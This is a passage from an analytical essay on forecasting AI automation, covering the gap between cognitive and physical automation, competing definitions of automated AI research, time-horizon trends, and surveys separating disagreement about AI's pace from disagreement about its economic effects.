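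The time between the two dates is less sensitive to these problems. It doesn't depend on the number of workers or the initial computing power, because changing either moves both dates equally. It depends only on the ratio of the two automation costs and on how fast computing power grows:

years between the dates = ln(cost ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Bara's growth rate looks far too low for the near future. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bara's ratio of the computation needed for physical work to that needed for cognitive work is at the upper end of the estimates he cites. Those estimates range from 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second for cognitive work and from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for physical work, so the ratio could be from a hundred to ten million.

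| Cost of physical work relative to cognitive work | Gap if computing power grows 22% a year | Gap if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 23 years | 5 years |
| 10,000 times | 46 years | 10 years |
| 10 million times | 81 years | 18 years |

The gap can therefore range from 5 to 81 years. The 18 years in the last row are probably too few for the ratio in that row, because computing power would have to grow ten-millionfold after cognitive work became automatable, and the supply of chips and electricity is unlikely to keep up. On the other hand, the model assumes that the computing power needed to automate each kind of work stays constant. If better software cut the amount needed for physical work a thousandfold, the gap would shrink by 35 years at Bara's growth rate.

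### Robots and automated research

Recent results suggest that physical skills may not need a separate, much more expensive kind of AI. Fable 5.2 is a general language model, yet it succeeded in 64.9 percent of trials on RoboDojo Sim, a test in which AI controls a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 29.8 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists robotics among the areas of substantial progress. Hinchcliffe, who cites the scores, cautions that doing well in a simulation is not the same as having a fleet of humanoid robots. A robot that failed about a third of the time would be of little use in a restaurant, where it couldn't reset the scene and try again.

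Some people also expect the gap between cognitive and physical automation to be short because designing robots and writing their software is largely cognitive work. Once AI can do all cognitive work, millions of AI systems could work on robotics at once, and the cost of automating physical work would fall quickly. Cotra's forecast that a self-sufficient AI population will probably exist within ten years is consistent with a short gap.

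How much this shortens the gap depends on how much of robotics research consists of thinking. Suppose human engineers would need 20 more years to develop a robot as capable as a typical manual worker, and 30 percent of that time goes into building and testing prototypes. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the project would take 7.4 years. It would still take 6 years if everything else were instant. AI might shorten the building and testing by running more tests in parallel or replacing them with simulations. That would work well for grasping and walking if skills learned in simulation carry over to real robots, but less well for learning how a joint wears after three years of use.

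The argument is strong against an eighty-year gap, which requires physical work to stay just as expensive to automate while AI does all the world's research. It is weaker as a reason to ignore the gap, because factories also have to build the robots. If they made a million capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total would not reach about 100 million until late in the seventh year. A forecaster who dates full automation of physical labor by adoption would therefore choose a later year than one who dates it by feasibility, which requires only that the first robots work.

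## Full automation of AI research

Automated research could speed up many fields besides robotics. If AI could do AI research, almost every forecast date might move earlier, including those for automating office work and for explosive growth. Many forecasters therefore watch AI research more closely than any other sector, even though only thousands of people work on advancing it.

Suppose that at today's pace AI able to do all cognitive work is 12 years away, and that AI takes over AI research in four years. If progress then becomes four times as fast, the remaining eight years of research take two, and the total wait is six years. If progress becomes only a third faster, the remaining research takes six years, and the total wait is ten. A forecast for the whole economy can therefore depend heavily on what the forecaster means by the automation of AI research.

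AI companies take the possibility seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a joint statement whose backers include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. According to the statement, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and there is a real risk that AI's capabilities will then grow too fast for people to understand or control. The companies benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough, but they also know more than outsiders about how their researchers work.

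### From writing code to replacing the staff

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, uses the loosest definition, which counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. By that standard, the leading companies started automating their research years ago.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used a similarly loose definition in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They adapted this from a much stricter definition, which required AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at the leading companies, and loosened it to avoid leading the participants. Twenty of the 25 named automating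 AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but because the definition was loose, they may have had quite different events in mind.

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. AI wrote 75 percent of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve that code, and the percentage doesn't show who decided what to build. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software their companies shipped.

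A more relevant measure is uplift, or how much faster researchers work with AI than without it, but companies often estimate it by asking their staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

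The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this milestone without laying anyone off, and its engineers could all still be doing valuable work, as long as losing them would hurt the company less than losing the AI.

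Ajeya Cotra defines full automation as the point at which firing all technical staff would slow the leading company's progress by less than 25 percent. This definition covers research as well as coding. In Planned Obsolescence she adds three milestones that apply to any sector. Adequacy is the point at which machines can make some progress without people, even if slowly. Parity is the point at which removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people. Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would speed the sector up. Chess has already reached supremacy, because human help makes a chess computer play worse.

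In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt sets a stricter threshold for full automation, which is met when firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5 percent.

A hypothetical lab shows how much these definitions differ. Its people and AI together make 100 units of progress a year, and the people would make 50 without AI.

| Definition | What has to be true | Units AI must produce without people |
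|---|---|---|
| Share of code | AI writes most of the code | 0 |
| Uplift | Researchers work faster with AI | 0 |
| Automated coder | In coding, losing AI would hurt more than losing the engineers | 0 |
| Adequacy | AI can make some progress alone | More than 0 |
| Parity | Losing AI would hurt more than losing the people | More than 50 |
| Full automation (Cotra) | Losing the people would slow progress by less than 25% | More than 75 |
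| Full automation (Greenblatt) | Losing the people would slow progress by about 5% | About 95 |
| Supremacy | Losing the people would speed up progress | More than 100 |

AI could write all of the lab's code and still produce nothing alone if it couldn't choose the experiments, which is why the first three rows require zero units. The order isn't completely fixed, because adequacy could come before the automated coder if AI could run a whole research program badly before it could code well. If the people would make 80 units without AI, parity would require AI to make more than 80 alone, which is stricter than Cotra's test for full automation.

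### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI, including chip factories, the machines inside them and power plants. She expects these two domains to determine how quickly all the others progress. The table combines the order and spacing she gave in early 2026 with her median dates for parity, which Greenblatt quotes.

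| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within about two years, so by early 2028 | After research supremacy |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of research parity | After production parity |

Cotra guessed that AI research had not yet reached adequacy, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked if it had. She also guessed that if agents had to replace every researcher, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. This would be hard to test, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. Adequacy may therefore pass unnoticed, though it is more informative than the share of code AI writes, which is easy to observe but has little to do with whether AI could work alone.

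She forecasts faster progress after research parity because AI would then act as millions of additional researchers. She thinks the resulting AI would need far less data to learn new skills, including operating robots and running factories. Progress in production would then depend mainly on building enough robots and installing AI in enough places.

Her median dates for parity in research and in production are only about two and a half years apart, which is half the shortest gap between cognitive and physical automation in the variations on Bara's model. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because production parity requires only that AI matter more than people do, and people could still be doing many physical tasks.

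### Faster coding and faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent on coding, and AI removes 90 percent of the coding time. The project now takes 73 days, so research goes only 1.37 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, it would go 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Weak links limit output in growth models in much the same way.

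| Share of research time that AI can reduce | Speed if AI removes 90% of that time | Speed if AI removes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Most of the acceleration comes in the last rows, so a lab could automate more and more of its work for years without a dramatic change in pace.

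Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that the same reasoning limits how much useful code a lab can produce if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In the example, researchers freed from all coding could do 1.43 times as much other work, so they would need only 1.43 times as much code. If a company's researchers produce several times as much code as before, either much of the new code is worth less than the old, or code can partly replace other work, for instance by letting researchers test ideas they would once have had to argue about. A large rise in code output is therefore compatible with either a small or a large uplift. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusions.

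In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end but was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. According to figures from the report in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes with about 75 percent AI involvement rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

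The lab's coding was more than 75 percent automated when measured by share of code, but at most about 12 percent automated when counting only changes that needed no repeated human help. Automation had not yet significantly accelerated research.

In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities. By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks before November 18, but launch counts are a poor measure of research speed because a lab can turn one advance into several products.

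Both accounts may be true, because AI could be a major factor in the lab's progress without accelerating it. Suppose the easy improvements are running out, so that the same staff would make 20 percent less progress this year than last. If AI raises their output by 25 percent, progress continues at last year's pace (0.80 × 1.25 = 1). Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models than the report covers, but he didn't estimate the speed-up, so the report remains the better evidence of its size.

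### Time horizons

Forecasters often use the length of tasks AI can do to predict when it will automate research. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR researchers involved, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, though the model itself might have taken a few minutes or many hours.

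In November 2026, METR reported that the abilities AI needs to do AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizons doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025.

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that automation requires and judge whether the horizon will keep doubling at the same pace. The table uses a hypothetical model with a 25-hour horizon and counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

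| Horizon required | First doubling takes 3.5 months, each later one 10% less than the last | Every doubling takes 3.5 months | First doubling takes 3.5 months, each later one 10% more than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 9 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| One year of work | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | 22 months | 34 months | 53 months |

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after about three years. An argument from Greenblatt makes this more plausible. AI that reliably notices and fixes its own mistakes could keep working on a task of any length, Greenblatt argues, so each doubling should eventually become easier than the one before. But nobody knows when that will start to apply to research in general.

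A time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that, compared with horizons on METR's tasks, horizons were about 20 times longer on software work that is easy to check and needs no new ideas, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked software work and three to five hours on the tasks inside AI companies.

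He attributes the long horizons to how AI works on such tasks. It writes a set of tests, tries something, looks at which tests fail and tries again, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. On two large software projects, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

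Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people often share METR's time-horizon trend as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, even though the trend is based on software engineering tasks. The objection is weaker for AI research, which includes a lot of software engineering, but METR's tasks probably represent the hardest parts of that research least well.

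### A list of research tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research task by task. O\*NET, the US government's occupational database, describes computer scientists' work in phrases like analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which are too vague to show what AI has taken over. Epoch AI instead lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, such as catching problems during a training run.

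It also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Google DeepMind's code changes would mostly belong at level 3 or 4, since they needed repeated guidance.

Even with a complete list of tasks, the automated share depends on which level counts as automated. Suppose a lab has 60 tasks, with 6 at level 5, 24 at level 4, 20 at level 3 and the rest lower. The automated share is 10 percent if only level 5 counts, 50 percent if level 4 is enough and 83 percent if level 3 is. Epoch AI also warns that some tasks may become unnecessary, such as writing memos, which AI systems might not need to send each other, and that AI may eventually do research in ways that a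 list based on human work would miss.

### Dates and what they assume

The AI Futures Model, a quantitative model from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone and later ones such as top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the first-quarter update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Later in 2026, the project moved its dates slightly earlier again. It now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

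METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) mainly criticizes the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to one of its 33 parameters. That parameter determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters.

Its date of about 2032 is for a different milestone, so it doesn't necessarily contradict a forecast of an automated coder in mid-2028. Even with 99 percent automation, a lab might still need its staff. If people do the last 1 percent and research can't continue without it, firing them would stop progress completely.

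In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a bit below 30, mainly because AI had done much better than he expected on large, easily checked software tasks. The choice of definition affected his forecast less than this new evidence did. He gave 30 percent for parity and perhaps 26 percent for his stricter definition. The two probabilities are close because he expected AI to improve quickly after reaching parity.

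His median date for research parity was early 2031, about a year after Cotra's. His median date for top-expert-dominating AI was about three and a half years after that. His median estimate of the time between the two events, given parity before 2035, was only about 1.75 years, which is consistent with those dates.

Suppose automation requires two steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, but there is only a 36 percent chance that both take one year, so the median for completing both is 11 years. The median dates for finishing the first step and finishing both are therefore ten years apart, even though the second step will probably take one year. Readers of timeline forecasts often subtract one median date from another, which can greatly exaggerate how long a forecaster expects to wait between milestones.

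### Whether partial automation is enough

If research accelerates sharply only after full automation, the strictest definitions of automation are the most important to track. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that research accelerates substantially before then. Greenblatt argues that much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, so AI that resembled very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed up progress a lot while people supplied the ideas.

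Small gains could also compound. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.37 times as fast as before. The next generation would take 8.8 months and the one after that 6.4. The total time would stay under four years, no matter how many generations followed. Toner and colleagues call this pattern an explosion.

They also describe a "fizzle", in which AI automates more and more research but each improvement requires so much additional work that progress levels off. If each generation in the example needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 13.1 months and the one after that takes 14.4, even though AI speeds up research each time.

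Coding alone can't produce a gain of 1.37 in every generation, since even if coding took no time, research would be only 1.43 times as fast. Each generation would have to take over another part of the work. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 15 of the 25 researchers distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. Greenblatt likewise thinks AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent.

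Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. A researcher can check a piece of software in seconds, but may need an expensive training run to test a new training method. If experiments take up 40 percent of research time and AI makes everything else instant, research becomes 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, a lab needs more computing power or better-chosen experiments. If better judgment halved the number of experiments, research would be five times as fast. Greenblatt says that AI would need research judgment at least as good as that of top human experts to get more out of expensive experiments than they do. He considers such judgment at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

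People may also keep finding new work to do. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", each round of automation reveals that further progress needs something else only people can contribute. Research could then go very fast without ever becoming fully automated.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Neither group is neutral, since companies attract people who believe in rapid progress, and academics told the interviewers that their colleagues might dismiss them as cranks for taking an intelligence explosion seriously. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view.

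Google DeepMind's finding fits the bottleneck view, but it's weak evidence against a later acceleration, because Amdahl's law predicts modest gains while people still guide most of the work, even if much larger gains come once they stop. The stronger case for a large acceleration before full automation depends on AI doing most of the research that doesn't need exceptional judgment, and on labs having enough computing power to test the results.

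How much other dates would then move depends on whether AI that is good at AI research is also good at other things. Toner and colleagues single out two uncertainties: how much data AI will need to learn a new kind of work, and how far other fields depend on experiments that must be done in sequence. For example, if a battery project needs eight three-month rounds of testing, each based on the results of the last, it will take two years even with an AI that plans each round in a second.

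## Disagreement about words and disagreement about the world

Greenblatt gave nearly the same probability for parity in AI research and for his stricter milestone of full automation. But AI Impacts' respondents gave dates about seventy years apart for what should have been a single event. A gap between two forecasts therefore doesn't by itself show whether people expect different futures or use the same words to mean different things.

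### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His main example, from William James, is a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People agree about how both of them moved but argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel turns as he walks.

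Chalmers's test for a merely verbal dispute is to ban the contested word, have each side restate its claim without it, and see whether they still disagree. If they do, the restated claims show what the dispute is about. Many disputes are partly verbal.

Forecasters can usually settle a dispute about a term by agreeing to stop using it. But sometimes the word itself matters, as Chalmers acknowledges, because a law or contract depends on it. When OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had a clause about AGI, the two companies couldn't have settled a dispute over that clause by dropping the term.

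### "AI will automate most work by 2035"

Suppose an AI forecaster says that AI will automate most work by 2035, and an economist says it won't. To tell whether they disagree about more than words, we need to replace "automate" and define "most work", because both are ambiguous. The table restates the forecaster's claim in four ways and gives hypothetical probabilities for each. All four versions measure work by the hours people spent on it in 2025.

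| By the end of 2035 | Economist | AI forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do over half of computer work as well and as cheaply as people | 80% | 90% |
| AI can do over half of all work, including physical work, as well and as cheaply as people | 35% | 60% |
| Firms have AI do over half of all work with nobody involved | 5% | 30% |
| Fewer than half as many people have jobs as in 2025 | 1% | 10% |

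The forecaster and the economist both think the first claim is probably true and the third is probably false, so if the forecaster meant the first and the economist was denying the third, their argument was about words. The second claim is the only one to which one of them gives a probability above 50 percent and the other a probability below it.

They still disagree about the third claim, which the economist thinks is 5 percent likely and the forecaster thinks is 30 percent likely. If firms can't hand over the work until AI can do it, this disagreement has two parts. The economist thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will be able to do the work, and about a 14 percent chance that firms will then hand it over in time. The forecaster's figures are 60 percent and 50 percent. If the economist accepted the forecaster's view of AI, her 5 percent would rise to about 9 percent. If she instead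 accepted his view of firms, it would rise to about 18 percent, so they disagree more about firms than about AI.

Some positions also conflict less than they seem to. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts views on AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" think AI will replace much of today's office work within about ten years, the "patient" expect changes to take several decades or longer, and the "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates. The alarmed and the excited could both be right if even more jobs appeared elsewhere. But the patient disagree with the alarmed about timing, and rewording their claims wouldn't change that.

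AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the wide range of published growth forecasts to three factual questions: whether AI will master tasks that have no clear measure of success, whether regulation and inertia will slow its adoption, and whether it can automate innovation. Agreeing on definitions would not settle any of them, but the article suggests evidence that could help. For example, if copywriters' pay fell while nurses' and teachers' pay did not, that would suggest AI was still limited to the easier tasks.

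But the article also describes a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and Korinek's 18 percent. The first number is a productivity gain over ten years, and comes from another version of the paper that gave 0.66 percent. The second is GDP growth in a single year, in a scenario where AI becomes able to do everything within two decades. Per year, the numbers differ about 250-fold, but they aren't rival forecasts, because Acemoglu could accept that full automation would bring 18 percent growth and not expect full automation within ten years.

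The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists Epoch AI's GATE model at 30 percent extra growth a year. He also quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, who doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Anyone who treated the model's output as Erdil's forecast would wrongly conclude that he disagrees with people who doubt growth will be that fast.

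### A survey that separates pace from effects

A survey can measure how much real disagreement remains by describing the same AI to everyone and asking what it would do to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, so respondents probably thought harder than most survey respondents do, but only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it.

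Respondents read three scenarios for AI in 2030 and gave the probability that each would be the best match for reality.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can | 47.4% |
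| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

According to the instructions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, though regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. AI counts as having a capability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Respondents then forecast the economy overall and in each scenario. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s overall, and 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62 percent in early 2026. The median forecasts for 2050 were 58.3 percent overall and 55 percent in the rapid scenario. Participation would fall to 59.2 percent even in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues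 attribute the 4.2-point difference between the slow and rapid scenarios to AI, which comes to roughly 10 million fewer workers.

These changes are large but far from explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, economists expected total factor productivity to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, about two and a half times its recent rate. That would still fall short of the test of three to five times normal productivity growth, even though machines would have surpassed people at most tasks about twenty years earlier.

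Economists gave several reasons for expecting modest effects, most often that new technologies spread slowly. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. This suggests they followed the instruction to treat capability and adoption separately.

### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether experts' forecasts differ because they disagree about the pace of AI or about its effects. They calculated this in four steps:

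1. They took each respondent's low, middle and high forecasts and fitted a probability curve to them, once for growth overall and once for growth in the rapid scenario.
2. They worked out a third curve for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Someone who expects 2.5 percent growth overall, and 3.5 percent in a rapid scenario with a 14 percent chance, must expect about 2.3 percent otherwise.
3. They pooled everyone's curves and calculated the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
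4. They divided the variance into four parts, according to whether it came from differences between scenarios or within them, and from disagreement between people or each person's own uncertainty.

Their appendix illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent in it and 2 percent otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent in it and 2.4 percent otherwise. The table compares these two with the real economists.

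| Source of variance in growth forecasts for 2030 | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario (effects) | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities (pace) | 11% | 0.3% |

A and B disagree mainly about the pace of AI. But among the economists, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about pace. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40 percent of the variance and disagreement about pace for 0.2 percent. AI experts and superforecasters show the same pattern. Most of the variance in the growth forecasts, though, comes from each economist being very unsure rather than from disagreement among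 them.

The 0.3 percent doesn't mean that economists agree about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20 percent. The method counts this disagreement only to the extent that it affects growth:

variance from disagreement about pace = variance of the probabilities × (growth gap between scenarios)²

A's and B's probabilities are each 0.15 from their average, so their variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. The pooled growth forecasts are 7.6 percent for the rapid scenario and about 2.2 percent otherwise, a gap of 5.4 points. Multiplying 0.0225 by 5.4² gives about 0.65, or 11 percent of the total variance of 6.05.

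For the economists, the published shares imply a gap of only about one point, so disagreement about pace can hardly matter. Even if half of the economists had been certain of rapid AI progress and the other half certain that it wouldn't happen, a one-point gap would still leave the variance from disagreement about pace about a third smaller than the variance from disagreement about effects.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also biases the comparison somewhat. If two economists agree about what each scenario would do to growth, but one expects slow progress and the other moderate progress, the method counts their difference as disagreement about effects. Such differences were common, since the middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17 to 60 percent. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so by a rough calculation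 the bias accounts for at most about two of the 16 points. After moving those two points, disagreement about effects would still be about six times as large.

A later survey supports the finding. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its regular panel. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the earlier survey, but the growth forecasts were about the same. That is the expected result if economists think the pace of AI will make little difference to growth.

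### Why Cunningham concluded the opposite

In 2025 Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI capabilities would improve, and less over how quickly firms would adopt AI or how well it could substitute for people.

The two conclusions describe different groups of people. Cunningham's list runs from Acemoglu, who expects AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, to Korinek and Suh's scenario in which it can do all of them within twenty. Such different assumptions about AI very likely explain much of the gap in projected growth. But some of the difference is economic, because Acemoglu's assumption about profitability lowers his estimate nearly as much as his assumption about what AI can do.

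Karger and colleagues' respondents mostly hold less extreme views. The pooled curves also cap growth at 10 percent a year to keep a few outliers from dominating the variance, so a forecast of 30 percent counts as 10. The cap is sensible for describing typical experts, but it means the survey provides little evidence about the dispute over explosive growth.

Karger and colleagues are probably right about disagreements among economists. Cunningham may well be right about the wider argument between economists and people who expect explosive growth, where people often have in mind AI much more capable than the rapid scenario describes.

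### What respondents imagine

The decomposition assumes that everyone who reads the rapid scenario imagines roughly the same AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which uses similar scenarios, gives some reason to doubt this. The critic who pointed out in November 2025 that the institute had reported expected vote shares as probabilities also objected to the scenarios. He thought even the slow one described AGI or something close to it, and that respondents had no way to say they expected less.

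One of the panel report's authors replied that "best matching" covers progress slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. The author added that some respondents had the opposite complaint and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. One reader therefore thought the same few paragraphs described near-AGI, while others thought they described existing AI. The institute later corrected its wording about vote shares, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, but that couldn't change how the panelists had interpreted the scenarios when they answered.

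Karger and colleagues' survey also asked for the best match, so it has a similar problem. Suppose we scored AI's capabilities on a scale where the moderate scenario is 50 and the rapid one is 100. Any score above 75 would count as rapid. One economist might imagine AI at 80 and forecast 3 percent growth, while another imagines it at 150 and forecasts 8 percent. The decomposition would record a large disagreement about effects, even if the two agreed completely about what AI at either level would do to the economy.

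Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and think the distortion is small. In their written explanations, most respondents who departed from the scenario assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That is only partly reassuring, because growth in weak-link models depends heavily on the work machines can't do. Economists who imagined robots with slightly different abilities could reasonably give quite different forecasts.

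A follow-up question could measure the problem. After forecasting growth in the rapid scenario, respondents could estimate how many of twenty named jobs, such as electrician and tax adviser, AI could fully do in the world they had imagined. If those estimates explained much of the spread in growth forecasts, some of the apparent disagreement about economics would be disagreement about what AI could do.

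Experts may also disagree more about AI than about growth. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all the questions the regular panel had answered by late 2025. In Karger and colleagues' survey, such disagreement accounted for about a sixth of the variation in economists' growth forecasts.

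### What forecasters expected of 2025

Past forecasts can show whether people who expect powerful AI soon and people who expect it later also differ in their near-term predictions. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted how AI would do in 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 percent, against an actual 40.7), and for a test of machine-learning research. They overestimated progress on a software benchmark and underestimated it on tests of computer use and cybersecurity. Their largest error was in cybersecurity, where the median forecast was 62 percent and the best AI reached 82.

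Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. For the benchmarks related to AI research, the first group's average score was −0.01 and the second group's was 0.06, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39 percent of the time.

The groups were equally accurate, but those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, and each group could have been closer on different tests. The comparison also provides little evidence about people with very late dates, since 90 percent of respondents expected HLMI by 2040.

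Still, someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks but a late date for HLMI. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil puts less weight on benchmarks as a sign of progress toward AGI. Under Chalmers's test, the two could stop saying "AGI", agree on next year's benchmark scores, and still disagree about whether an AI with those scores could run a research project or manage a client's account. Their dispute would then be factual, about how well benchmarks predict real work, and another year of accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle it.

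Revenue is closer to what they disagree about, because customers pay for AI they find useful. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, since the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure, at the high end of the growth rates many respondents assumed, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

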